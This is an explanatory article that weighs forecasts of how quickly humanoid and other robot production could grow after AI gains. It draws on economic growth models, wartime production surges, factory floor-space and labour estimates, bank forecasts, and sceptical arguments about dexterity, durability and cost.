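If the United States diverted 13% of its output, roughly what it now spends on buildings and equipment, this would take about five years. If it diverted only 0.1%, this would take about twelve. Because most of the growth comes from compounding, a 130-fold cut in investment little more than doubles the time.

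The detailed calculation covers 71 industry groups. Machinery and metals double within months, while electricity and other utilities grow most slowly because they are already large and power stations need a lot of capital. With a half-year construction delay and half of output reinvested, utilities take 4.3 years to double and 2.3 years to double again. The fleet passes 20 million robots in about the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth if factories run day and night.

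These numbers are far below Todd's figure of a billion robots a year within five years, even though Binder assumes that robots can already do every job and that no special part is scarce. The comparison is not quite fair, because Binder looked for the route that makes the whole economy grow fastest, which doesn't need many robots early on. A plan that put robot production first could make more robots sooner.

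Binder also tested how much sooner utilities would double if existing buildings and machines were torn down or converted. The gain was a few months at most, because most existing capital either makes things people still need or is housing, which is no use for building factories. Car plants might still supply an early batch of robots. But growth on this scale would depend on new construction, and Binder expects that investors would at first bid up the price of machinery and builders, so physical goods would become more expensive before they got cheaper.

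### Tasks that robots cannot do

All these growth rates assume that machines can do every job in production. If some jobs still needed people, the shortage of workers could return. Binder answers that workers who lost other jobs could do the remaining ones. If people still had to handle one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, and by then engineers would probably have automated those tasks. He adds that childcare, singing and medicine don't matter here, because factories can expand without them.

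The economists Jones and Tonetti reach a much less dramatic conclusion about automation in general. They found that most past growth from automation in the United States came from machines that improved quickly, with capital productivity on individual tasks rising at least three percentage points a year faster than labour productivity. When they simulated future automation, including by AI, growth sped up remarkably slowly. They attribute this to what they call weak links. Most production needs many different tasks, and extra output from the automated ones compensates poorly for a shortage of the others.

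Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is low when one task can't easily replace another. At an elasticity of one half, chosen here for illustration, output rises by a factor of

1 / (a/m + (1 − a)/h)

where a is the share of tasks that machines do, m is the factor by which machine work has grown, and h is the factor by which human work on the remaining tasks has grown. If machines do 95% of tasks and get 100 times as much done while human work stays the same, output rises only about 17-fold, and it can never rise more than 20-fold. If machines do 80% of tasks, the ceiling is fivefold.

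Binder replies, in effect, that h would change. If everyone moved to the last twentieth of the tasks, human work on those tasks would grow twentyfold. That seems right if most people can learn the remaining tasks, such as fetching, inspecting or untangling cables. It is less convincing if the tasks require rare skills, because a laid-off warehouse worker can't quickly learn to repair the machines that print advanced chips.

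Jones and Tonetti calibrate their model to the history of automation, while Binder assumes robots have already learned every physical job. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he argues that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen, and concedes that they may be right. He is more critical of the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would add about 1% to US output over a decade, which he says essentially freezes AI at its 2023 abilities. Epoch AI's review of the arguments, *Explosive Growth from AI*, accepts that standard models predict accelerating growth once machines replace labour, but cautions that other bottlenecks may also have shaped past growth rates.

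### Regulation, adoption and reinvestment

Governments could also refuse to let robots take over. Binder expects regulation to slow the process but thinks the large profits would make it very hard to stop. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would move to a neighbouring state, and if the United States banned them, China would gain a much larger industrial base. Even an agreement between the two countries would fail unless they could keep the technology from everyone else.

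This argument gives more reason to expect growth somewhere than to expect it at the speed he calculates. His rates are for an industrial economy that makes nearly everything it needs, whereas a small country that welcomed robots would at first have to import much of its machinery, possibly from countries that had restricted robots.

He treats slow adoption as a delay of a few years, which is small compared with the uncertainty about whether AI with human abilities arrives in 2030 or 2050. He argues that firms would find AI workers easier to adopt than cars or trains, because AI workers would be more like new skilled employees than a new technology. Generative AI has already spread faster than the personal computer did. But a few years is a large error when predicting whether production will reach a billion robots within five years of a breakthrough.

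It is also unclear who would want all the output. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked how the economy could keep doubling if people didn't want that many more goods. Others replied that companies and governments could always use more factories to compete with one another, most obviously in an arms race. Binder makes the same point with two countries of equal size, one that reinvests everything and one that reinvests half. After two years, the first produces about twice as much as the second. Such competition could keep reinvestment high, but it depends on political choices that can't be predicted from industry data. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder had shown that an industrial explosion is possible but not how likely it is.

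### Parts that are hard to make

Input-output tables add up each industry's purchases in dollars, so a shortage of one component may not show up in the total. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suspected that advanced computer chips would be the main obstacle, since doubling their production every year might be very difficult. Binder replied that chips make up too small a share of the economy's capital to hold it back, and that chip makers could offset long construction times by starting more factories. He also admitted that he had not studied the question in detail, and that a chip bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger industry. Another reader suggested that only the most advanced chips might be a problem, because makers could expand production of older types more easily.

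The estimates for the robots themselves have the same weakness. No official table covers a general-purpose robot industry, so Binder estimated the robot maker's inputs by averaging existing tables, weighted 40% machinery, 30% electronics, 20% motor vehicles and 10% electrical equipment. He also assumed that its factories would resemble car plants. The same assumptions make Todd's conversion estimate doubtful, and an average can't reveal a shortage of precision gearboxes or screws. Binder also expects that minerals won't stop growth, partly because mining is a small share of output.

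In his test of higher costs, an economy running day and night would still double every year and a half if robots and computing cost ten times as much, so expensive gears would not matter much in the long run. The test is less informative about a part whose makers can't expand quickly at any price, because the number of robots would then depend on how much of that part they could make.

Binder also leaves out the time buyers wait for their equipment orders, which can be years for turbines and transformers. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* counts only the time it takes to make the equipment. This is reasonable over several doublings, because equipment makers can expand and work through their backlogs. But in the first few years, robot makers would be competing for machine tools, which Binder notes are in short supply.

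## The case for millions of robots a year, limited by factories

Binder calculated how fast an economy could grow once machines did every job, assuming that no special part would run short. Denain and Rivière looked at the first few years, when people would still be building the robot factories. They supposed that robots suddenly became able to do most manual tasks and that buyers had almost unlimited money, but that ordinary engineers, managers and workers ran everything. They mostly set aside robots building robots, which they expect to matter only after many capable robots are at work. Under these conditions, they think factories could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year about three years after demand jumps, which is at most a hundredth of Todd's billion.

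One analysis applied the speed-up from past emergencies to today's growth, then checked whether factories and parts could keep pace.

### Growth before a demand shock

| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of annual production, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months |
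| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months |

Denain and Rivière doubt that humanoid production will keep doubling every six months. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and most buyers so far want humanoids for research or marketing. In *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025 but commercial deployments remain limited*, the market-research firm Interact Analysis counted more than 20,000 humanoids made in 2025 and found that customers had put only about a tenth of them to real-world use. Laboratories and showrooms can't keep buying four times as many robots every year, so growth will slow unless the robots become useful for ordinary work.

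The trend is still some evidence of what the industry can do. Humanoids are growing faster than many products did at a similar stage. Makers have barely started to invest in automated production lines, because demand has not yet required them.

Growth can also pick up again in older markets. Annual production of robotic arms was close to hundreds of thousands in the 1990s. Sales then levelled off for a long time, until Chinese manufacturing started a new period of growth in the 2010s. Sales of four-legged robots rose quickly after Chinese firms undercut the American maker Boston Dynamics by more than 90%, and the cheapest now cost about $1,600.

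If all these trends continued to 2031, the world would have about 75 million humanoids, 24 million four-legged robots, 312 million drones and 593 million wheeled robots. These look like running totals rather than annual production, since annual output of wheeled robots, doubling every 42 months, would reach only about 108 million in 2031. Denain and Rivière consider the humanoid figure by far the most speculative of the four.

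### Growth after past demand shocks

To estimate how much a sudden rise in demand could speed up production growth, they collected cases in which a war forced makers of complex goods to expand quickly. The first two columns of numbers below are theirs, and the other two are calculated from those.

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | After divided by before | Doubling time after |
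|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 2.2 | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 1.7 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 1.4 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | none | 4.65-fold | 4.7 | 5 months |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 1.2 | 30 months |
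| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | none | 1.7-fold | 1.7 | 16 months |

Denain and Rivière use a speed-up of 1.4 to 2.2 times, the range of the cases they call most comparable. Speed-ups in the full table run from 1.2 to 4.7 times, so their range leaves out the highest and lowest cases.

There are reasons to set aside both the synthetic rubber and drone figures. American synthetic rubber started from almost nothing, which makes any growth look enormous, and the industry still took four years to build with government money and wartime urgency. The 1.32-fold growth figure for drones probably mixes military drones with the much larger civilian market, since it is close to the 1.29-fold yearly growth of drones of every kind. Ukrainian workshops with no purpose-built factories grew far faster, from almost nothing to more than 2 million drones a year. If the figure does mix the two markets,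 military drones alone would belong near the top of the table.

The choice of range matters because the speed-up compounds each year. Suppose humanoid factories make 200,000 robots a year and production doubles every nine months, or grows 2.5-fold a year. A speed-up of 1.4 raises annual growth to 3.5-fold, and a speed-up of 2.2 raises it to 5.5-fold. After three years, production would be between 9 and 34 million a year, close to the 10 to 30 million that Denain and Rivière give. The table's full range of speed-ups would give about 5 million to over 300 million.

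The 300 million can be ruled out, since it would take nearly 12-fold growth every year and nothing in the table grew faster than 4.65-fold. Three years at 4.65-fold would take production from 200,000 to 20 million, so even their upper figure of 30 million needs faster growth than any of the six cases achieved. Dividing growth after a shock by growth before it works well for an industry that was growing slowly, but it probably overstates how much one that is already growing fast can speed up.

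It is unclear whether wartime cases are a good guide to robot production. A robot that could replace much of the world's manual labour would be worth far more than tanks or shells, so manufacturers would have more money and stronger reasons to solve problems quickly. But wartime governments can order whole industries to change what they make. Either way, no example in the table reached the 4.3-month doubling time needed to go from today's output to a billion humanoids a year in five years.

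### Building and staffing the factories

Tesla's car plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière consider it one of the better comparisons for a robot factory, because car assembly resembles humanoid assembly more than most factory work does. They estimate that unlimited money could cut the time to build a new robot factory in China from the usual ten to twelve months to between six and nine.

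Western firms usually need two years or more to build a new plant, but they could save time by converting car plants, which takes six to ten months in the United States. Ford took eight to ten months to convert its 3-million-square-foot Louisville plant from combustion-engine to electric vehicles. Switching to humanoids would probably require replacing more of the equipment, since Ford's plant still makes vehicles. Conversion saves little time in China, where firms can build a new factory just as quickly.

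The number of factories needed depends on how many robots each square foot of factory space can produce a year. RoboFab, a factory run by the American company Agility, has 70,000 square feet and a target of 10,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière assume it could make 60% of that, or about 0.09 robots per square foot a year. At that rate, making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

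RoboFab currently makes 150 to 500 humanoids a year, so the estimate relies on output 12 to 40 times higher than the factory has reached. Car plants support the estimate better, since they make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot.

Floor space also gives a lower estimate for Todd's idea of converting the car industry. At 0.1 cars per square foot, the factories that make 90 million cars each year take up about 900 million square feet, and the same space would yield around 80 million humanoids. That is about a tenth of Todd's estimate, which compared weights, and close to the one robot per car in *AI 2027*. A billion humanoids a year would take about 2,000 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Humanoids are much smaller than cars, so makers may learn to fit more production into the same space, but nobody has yet run a humanoid factory at full scale.

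Labour looks like a smaller problem. Building one of these giant factories takes about 2,000 people, so building 20 at once would take 40,000. Denain and Rivière estimate that running them would take between 40,000 workers, if staffing resembles that of battery plants, and 120,000, if it resembles that of car plants. RoboFab plans for 500 staff, or 12 humanoids per worker a year, and at that rate 20 giant factories would need almost 800,000 workers. Larger plants should need fewer people per robot, but Denain and Rivière's range implies 80 to 250 humanoids per worker a year.

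An industry this profitable could find even 800,000 workers without much difficulty. Most of the jobs need no advanced skills, and firms could train people during the year or so of construction. However, the count covers only workers in the assembly plants, not those who would make the motors, gears and sensors.

### Three years after a shock at the end of 2027

Denain and Rivière consider an example in which demand jumps at the end of 2027. They assume that by then humanoid production will be doubling every nine months instead of every six, and that factories will be making about 200,000 a year. If production then sped up as much as it did in past emergencies, it would reach 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

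Their estimate from factories and parts is lower. Companies would spend much of 2028 building factories, which leaves about two years of fast production. They would also have to expand the supply of reducers, since today's supply is enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. The last column below shows the doubling time needed to reach each level of production in three years, starting from 200,000 a year.

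| Humanoids a year by the end of 2030 | How likely Denain and Rivière think it is | Doubling time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 3 million | Clearly achievable | 12 to 9 months |
| 5 to 10 million | Plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and several waves of factories finish on time | 8 to 6 months |
| Over 15 million | Needs unusual luck and probably simple hands | Under 6 months |

The level described as clearly achievable requires no shock, since production would pass 3 million robots a year by the end of 2030 if it kept doubling every nine months. Reaching 5 to 10 million would be harder, because makers would have to return to roughly their 2022 to 2025 growth rate at many times the volume, after losing most of a year to construction.

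Production of other kinds of robot could grow further. Denain and Rivière expect 8 to 15 million four-legged robots a year by the end of 2030, because they are simpler and makers already build more of them. They think 100 to 200 million drones a year is achievable and 300 to 500 million physically plausible, since drone makers don't have to wait for purpose-built factories.

If humanoid production reached 10 million a year at the end of 2030 and kept doubling every six months for another year, the fleet would reach about 28 million at the end of 2031. In Binder's calculation for the United States, the fleet passes 20 million robots in about the fourth year. His figure covers one country and this one covers the world, but the two methods share few assumptions, so their rough agreement gives both estimates some support.

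The example gives little detail about what happens after 2030. To match Todd's five years, production would have to rise from 10 million to a billion during 2031 and 2032, doubling every 3.6 months. If it doubled every six months, it would reach a billion in early 2034. If growth slowed to the 10 to 16 months per doubling that Denain and Rivière estimate for mature kinds of robot after a shock, it would get there between 2036 and 2039. Robots that helped to build factories could shorten any of these times, an effect that Denain and Rivière left out.

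### Whether the world is on that path

Humanoid shipments in 2026 are slightly ahead of the path this example needs. From 16,000 in 2025, shipments would reach 64,000 in 2026 if they doubled every six months, or about 40,000 if they doubled every nine. Counterpoint counted 38,000 shipped in the first nine months, so the year's total will be about 54,000 even if the fourth quarter only matches the third. Reaching 200,000 a year by the end of 2027 would require production to double every ten months from the third quarter's rate, which looks achievable.

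The date of the shock is much less certain. Denain and Rivière published a set of robotics questions with Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts into one. In early December 2026, 16 Metaculus forecasters expected general-purpose robots to be able to build a small house on their own by August 2032. Robots could take over much factory and warehouse work without being able to build a house, but the forecast suggests that a leap in ability at the end of 2027 would be early.

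On Metaculus, 31 forecasters gave an 80% chance that some organisation or state will launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031. Investors put $4.3 billion into humanoids in 2025, according to Bank of America Institute's *Physical AI, part 2* (2026), so one such project would be over a hundred times larger.

In July 2026, the 112 forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot* gave a 74% chance that a robot able to learn new tasks from video would sell for under $20,000 before 2030, up from 45% in October 2025.

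The closest forecasting question on sales is Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024), which covers only robots for domestic tasks. In October 2025 its 23 forecasters expected 3.47 million to be sold before 2031. If factories doubled production every nine months after 2027, they would have made about that many humanoids of all kinds by then, so the forecasters seem to have expected either faster growth or a very large share going to homes. The forecast deserves little weight because so few people contributed to it.

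### What the investment banks expect by 2035

Banks forecast how many robots customers will buy, and their main forecasts assume steady improvement rather than a sudden leap. Denain and Rivière instead asked how many robots factories could make if almost everyone wanted one.

In the Goldman Sachs report *Humanoid Robot*, Du and Isayama (2024) forecast 1.4 million humanoid shipments in 2035, four times the bank's estimate a year earlier. They expected these robots to fill 10 to 15% of jobs in car-making and in dangerous work such as coal mining, disaster rescue and nuclear maintenance. As a check, they calculated that replacing 5% of those workers would take 1.1 million robots and replacing 15% would take about 3.5 million. Coal mining accounts for nearly half of each figure, and car-making for over a third.

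Those are numbers of robots at work, so they can't be compared directly with annual shipments. Goldman Sachs assumed that a robot lasts five years, and its 2024 report, *The global market for humanoid robots could reach $38 billion by 2035*, forecast just over 250,000 shipments in 2030, almost all for industry. If shipments then grew steadily to 1.4 million in 2035, about 4 million robots would be working at the end of that year, slightly more than the highest figure in the test.

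The forecast is for robots that do a few kinds of structured or dangerous work. Du and Isayama thought the hardware was mostly ready but were unsure whether a general-purpose robot could handle household jobs such as caring for elderly people. In their optimistic case, shipments reach a million a year in 2031, while in their pessimistic case mass production of the best robots is delayed by two years. Emerson Alden, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, gives Goldman's pessimistic figure for 2035 as 700,000.

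In February 2026 Goldman Sachs still expected shipments of 1.38 million robots in 2035, with 51,000 in 2026 and 76,000 in 2027, according to Deep News' *Goldman Sachs on "Spring Festival Gala Robots"* (2026). Its analysts expected most of the near-term growth to come from security patrols and customer service in places such as hotels and banks, where a robot doesn't need skilful hands. The 2027 forecast already looks low, since it is only about a fifth above the annual rate of shipments in the third quarter of 2026.

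Bank of America Institute forecasts much higher humanoid shipments, of 90,000 in 2026, 1.2 million in 2030 and 10 million in 2035. Shipments would double about every 13 months until 2030 and every 20 months after that. The bank's analysts assume that AI will work better in unpredictable surroundings, that ageing populations and labour shortages will create demand, and that robot makers can use the electric-car industry's existing suppliers and factories. They also expect the cost of parts for a Chinese-built humanoid to fall from $35,000 in 2025 to under $17,000 by 2030.

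The forecast of 90,000 shipments in 2026 looks too high by Counterpoint's count, since makers would have to ship 52,000 robots in the last quarter. The forecast for 2030 is less surprising. Shipments of 1.2 million in 2030 and 1.8 million in 2031 imply a rate of about 1.5 million a year at the end of 2030, the bottom of the range that Denain and Rivière call clearly achievable.

Bank of America's analysts also warn that humanoids are too fragile for factories that run day and night, repairs are expensive, batteries run down quickly, and safety standards for working beside people are still emerging. Several of these problems would raise the cost per hour above Todd's figure, which depends on robots working around the clock for three years.

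Other forecasts for 2035 fall between the two banks or below them:

| Forecaster | Humanoids made or sold in 2035 |
|---|---|
| Interact Analysis | Over 700,000 |
| Goldman Sachs | 700,000 to 1.4 million |
| Berg Insight | About 2.2 million |
| Bank of America | 10 million |

The first figure comes from Controls, Drives & Automation's *Humanoid robot revenue to reach $15bn by 2035* (2026), which reports that Interact Analysis expects commercial demand to take off in 2032. Berg Insight, another market-research firm, forecasts 26 million robots a year by 2040, according to the trade publication I-Connect007. The 2.2 million for 2035 is implied by Berg Insight's growth rate of about 64% a year.

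Morgan Stanley's forecast of 13 million humanoids by 2035, included in Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026), is for the total fleet rather than annual shipments. Bank of America forecasts that makers will ship 26 million robots from 2031 to 2035, so if robots last five years, its fleet would be twice as large as Morgan Stanley's.

A sharp improvement in robots' abilities before 2035 would make most of these forecasts too low, including Goldman's, which assumes demand from only a few kinds of work. The forecasts would be too high if the robots stayed unreliable. Du and Isayama found investors just as divided in early 2024, when the most optimistic expected as many as 200 million humanoids eventually and the most sceptical thought they would never work.

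## The case for decades rather than years

The forecasts by Todd, Kokotajlo, Binder, and Denain and Rivière all start from a robot that can do most manual work. The journalist Timothy Lee expects the step from such a prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap robots to take 10 to 20 years, and he thinks nobody is close to building the prototype. He made his case in a June 2026 Asterisk debate with Ajeya Cotra of METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, about when AI could keep itself running without people. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years, while Lee expects it to take about 50.

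Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years is less pessimistic than it sounds. Suppose the right robot existed today, makers started at the current rate of 64,000 a year, and each robot lasted three years. To have 100 million robots at work, makers would have to double annual production about every 12 months to get there in ten years, or about every 25 months to get there in twenty. For a billion robots, the doubling times are 9 and 18 months. Commercial forecasters expect humanoid production to grow at roughly that pace. The timeline stretches to decades because the wait for the prototype is added to Lee's 10 to 20 years, and because Lee doubts that early robots would pay for themselves.

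### Delivery robots and robotaxis

Lee's caution comes from watching simpler machines. Starship makes a sidewalk robot, essentially a box on wheels, that delivers lunch at four miles an hour. Lee saw it at George Mason University six years before the debate and wrote that such robots seemed about to be everywhere. They already worked, and he knows of no hardware breakthrough they still needed. Starship has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee isn't sure why, but he suspects a mix of engineering work on reliability and repair, the cost of people to maintain the robots, and thin profits.

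His other example is Waymo, the robotaxi company. Ten years ago its software already handled 99% of cases correctly, and people tried to extrapolate to 99.99%, which proved very hard to reach. Waymo's technology now works, but Lee expects that replacing most taxi drivers will take years more, because factories and regulatory approval take time.

Neither case applies directly to factories. Delivering a lunch earns very little, while a robot that replaces a worker paid $20 an hour for a 40-hour week saves about $40,000 a year, which would pay for a lot of maintenance. A driving error can kill someone, whereas a robot that drops a part in a fenced-off cell usually stops work for only a few minutes. Factories can therefore use robots that are well short of 99.99% reliable, as long as someone is there to deal with the stops.

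### Specialised machines with a person beside them

Lee also thinks most buyers will find something cheaper than a humanoid. He argues that for most tasks, a simpler and more durable robot can do 90% of the work if a person sets the box of parts next to it. Firms would raise the robot's share to 95% or 99% and keep paying someone to do the rest.

Parcel sorting fits this pattern. Shaun Edwards (2026), in *Humanoids won't scale on factory floors until costs drop*, puts the best humanoid demonstrations at around 1,000 picks an hour and specialised sorting robots at between 1,300 and nearly 3,000. Edwards is the technology chief of Plus One Robotics, which sells parcel-handling systems, so he has a commercial interest in the comparison. Some researchers and car makers share his doubts. Ben Armstrong of MIT told the New York Times that a humanoid can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar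 problem", according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026). General Motors is trying robots with arms and hands but no legs.

Even where a humanoid has a job, it may be only one of several machines doing the work. In *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, Torka describes how the Figure 03 robot is to sort incoming parts into a trolley at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Automated vehicles then take the parts to the line, and people fit them to the cars.

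If Lee is right, the number of humanoids is a poor guide to how far machines take over physical work. Binder expects displaced workers to move into whatever tasks are left, but Lee points out that those tasks are scattered. A mine in Chile that needs a person for the last 1% of its work needs someone in Chile to do it.

### Touch and hands

Humanoids can dance, but Lee thinks their hands are far behind human ones, because picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right force. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several factory robots, made this argument much more fully in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025).

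A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers anaesthetised her fingertips, she took four times as long and could not pick up a match that had fallen on the table.

Figure and Tesla planned to train their humanoids on video of people working, which records where the fingers go but not how hard they press. Brooks argues that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text only because engineers had already worked out how to capture and prepare the right signal. Speech recognition, for example, relies on sound processing that telephone engineers developed to keep the parts of the sound a listener needs. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and replay touch.

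Brooks is just as doubtful about the hands. After sixty years, industrial robots still usually have a two-fingered gripper or a suction cup for a hand, and no one has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industry. He expects the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. In fifteen years, he thinks, there will be plenty of robots that people call humanoids, but they will have wheels for feet and many will have grippers for hands.

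One of Brooks's readers objected by pointing to a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and holds a job. Brooks replied that she works as a law clerk and could not do most factory work, such as finding an object by feel in a space she can't see into. Another suggested that robots could use infrared, ultrasound or other sensors instead of touch, and Brooks said he was arguing only against relying on ordinary cameras. A third noted that sceptics had once made the same argument about language, which machines learned without any experience of the things words refer to.

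The argument is persuasive against training on video alone, but less so against humanoids in general. Figure, one of the two companies Brooks singled out, has already moved partly toward his view by putting touch sensors and cameras in its newest robot's hands. Brooks's ten-year estimate is a rule of thumb he calls his third law of robotics, and he didn't derive it from the evidence on touch. He also has a commercial interest, since his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots.

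If Brooks is right about the danger of falls, humanoids could be used in fewer places. A walking robot pumps energy into its legs to stay upright, and those legs can hit someone hard when it falls. Doubling a robot's height multiplies both its mass and this energy by eight. Brooks advises people to stay three metres from a full-size walking robot and expects no certification for shared spaces until someone finds a safer design. One commenter, apparently from the robot maker Agility, replied that factories routinely separate robots from workers and that a robot safe enough to leave its enclosure was about two years away. Fencing off robots is a small inconvenience in a warehouse, but it rules out nursing and housework.

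### Whether bodies or software hold robots back

Cotra asked whether humanoids are not very useful because of bad bodies or bad brains, and leaned towards brains. She thinks much of the delay in self-driving cars was also a wait for better software, which weakens Lee's Waymo example. If software is the main gap, every capable body already built becomes useful when the software arrives, and makers would already have a growing production line to extrapolate from.

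Figure's results from September 2026 support her. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the company tested its humanoids on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes they had not seen before. The robots completed 56% of trials, about six times the 9% completed with a version of the software trained without Figure's data on human behaviour. The figures are the company's own, and the robots still failed 44% of the time. The tasks are also fairly easy for a robot with little sense of touch. Benjie Holson, a colleague whom Brooks quotes, notes that folding towels needs only a pinch grip and precision of one to three centimetres.

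Robots under remote control also help separate the two explanations, because a person takes the place of the robot's software. The student-built machine that made coffee and folded laundry suggests that cheap bodies can do a good deal. Holson adds that operators get almost no sense of force or touch through the controls, so remote control may understate what a body can do. Durability is at least partly a hardware problem, because better software can reduce falls and clumsy movements but can't stop a gear from wearing out.

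### What humanoids do at work, and what fails

The best record comes from a 2025 pilot at the Spartanburg plant, where the earlier Figure 02 loaded sheet-metal parts for welding. BMW Group reports ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday over ten months, more than 90,000 parts moved, and about 1,250 operating hours. Ten months of such shifts would total nearly 2,200 hours. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* mentions six months of daily running, which would total about 1,300 hours, closer to BMW's reported operating hours.

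Figure's robot had to load three parts in each 84-second cycle. It loaded 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours, an average of one cycle every 150 seconds. It may have spent some of that time waiting for other machines, so the average doesn't prove that it was slow. Figure also set targets of over 99% correct loading and no human interventions in a shift, but its account doesn't include the results. At the required pace, a robot would complete about 430 cycles in a ten-hour shift, so it would make about four bad loads a shift at 99% accuracy and about one a month at 99.99%.

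Figure describes hardware failures as minimal and gives no count. The forearm failed most often, because it packs three joints, wiring and electronics into a small space that gets hot. Figure redesigned the wrist electronics for its next model and retired the Figure 02 fleet, so there is no way to tell from the pilot how long the robots would have lasted. In August 2026, BMW's logistics head in Spartanburg said its humanoids were "still slower than humans" but stressed that they were developing quickly, according to Carscoops.

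Makers in China report better numbers on equally narrow jobs. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes a sewing robot from Aitu that separates pieces of one type of fabric with 97% success. Another robot, the G2, completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error, and on a different line it cut a hole-tapping job from 18 seconds to as little as 12.9. Aitu's general manager, Lou Lingtong, said humanoids still can't run a whole production flow without people, and he expects their use across several tasks to start growing between 2028 and 2030.

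Aitu estimates that its robot would pay for itself in about 18 months. On one eight-hour shift, six days a week, that is about 3,700 hours, or three times what the BMW pilot recorded. Xinhua lists heat, durability and component life among the problems of continuous work.

Most humanoids run for two to four hours on a charge, while shifts last eight to twelve, according to McKinsey's *Humanoid robots*. This is probably the easiest of Lee's objections to answer. A robot that ran for three hours and charged for one would still work 18 hours a day. Its hardware would cost a third more per working hour than if it ran continuously, and swappable batteries would remove most of that increase.

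### What an hour costs when robots wear out

Todd's estimate of $0.38 an hour for hardware assumed a $10,000 robot that works around the clock for three years. The hourly cost is the price divided by the hours the robot works before it wears out, so the effects of shorter shifts and a shorter life multiply.

| How long the robot works | Total hours | $10,000 robot | $30,000 robot | $100,000 robot |
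|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around the clock for three years | 26,300 | $0.38 | $1.10 | $3.80 |
| Eight hours a day for three years | 8,800 | $1.10 | $3.40 | $11 |
| Eight hours a day for one year | 2,900 | $3.40 | $10 | $34 |
| As long as the BMW pilot | 1,250 | $8 | $24 | $80 |

The last row uses the length of a trial, which doesn't measure how soon such a robot wears out. Even so, a $10,000 robot would be cheaper than a worker on $20 an hour in every case in the table. A $30,000 robot that lasted a year on single shifts and worked at half a person's speed would cost about $20 for each hour of human work it replaced, before any repairs.

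The price therefore matters as much as the working life, and the robots that sell for under $30,000 are not built for industry. McKinsey puts the cost of most prototypes at $150,000 to $500,000 and thinks it has to fall to between $20,000 and $50,000 to compete with human labour. It says Unitree's humanoids, some of which cost less than $10,000, have limited safety features and almost no carrying capacity. Over three years, the purchase price of a $150,000 robot works out at about $5.70 an hour if it works around the clock and $17 an hour if it works eight hours a day. This fits Edwards's view that only plants with several shifts can justify one. Roland Berger projects an operating cost of about $2 an hour for a robot that costs $20,000 to $30,000. To keep the purchase price alone within $2 an hour, the robot would have to work for 10,000 to 15,000 hours, at least eight times the length of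 the BMW pilot.

Repairs could cost more than the robot. Todd allowed a third of the purchase price a year for maintenance, which is about $64 a week for a $10,000 robot. Lee describes a robot whose elbow motor grinds down after a week and has to go back to the factory. If each repair cost $500, a weekly breakdown would add about $3 an hour even if the robot worked around the clock. To stay within Todd's allowance, the robot would have to run about eight weeks between repairs.

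Supervision adds a smaller cost. Edwards expects one person to oversee 50 or more robots, which at a wage of $20 an hour comes to at most $0.40 per robot per hour. Under full remote control, each robot needs its own operator and saves no labour.

### How a short life shrinks the fleet

At a steady output of 10 million robots a year, cutting a robot's life from three years to one shrinks the fleet from 30 million to 10 million. If the robots also work eight hours a day instead of 24, the fleet does a ninth as much work as before. With one-year lives, Todd's billion robots a year would produce a fleet that levels off at one billion instead of three.

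While production is doubling every year, the same cut reduces the fleet by less, from 12.6 million to 7.2 million. Makers can compensate for robots lasting a third as long with about 1.6 extra doublings of production, which take 19 months if production doubles every year and nearly five years if it doubles every three. Wear alone would therefore delay a large fleet by years rather than decades. Wear could do more harm by reducing demand, because makers have no reason to keep doubling production if their robots cost more per hour than workers do.

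### What would count against this position

Lee told Asterisk that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids would be a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots were not amazing. Cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks if people redesigned machines to have, say, bigger knobs. He would also watch cost and ease of repair. If robotics advanced quickly but makers produced very few humanoids, he would take it as a sign that people were still essential.

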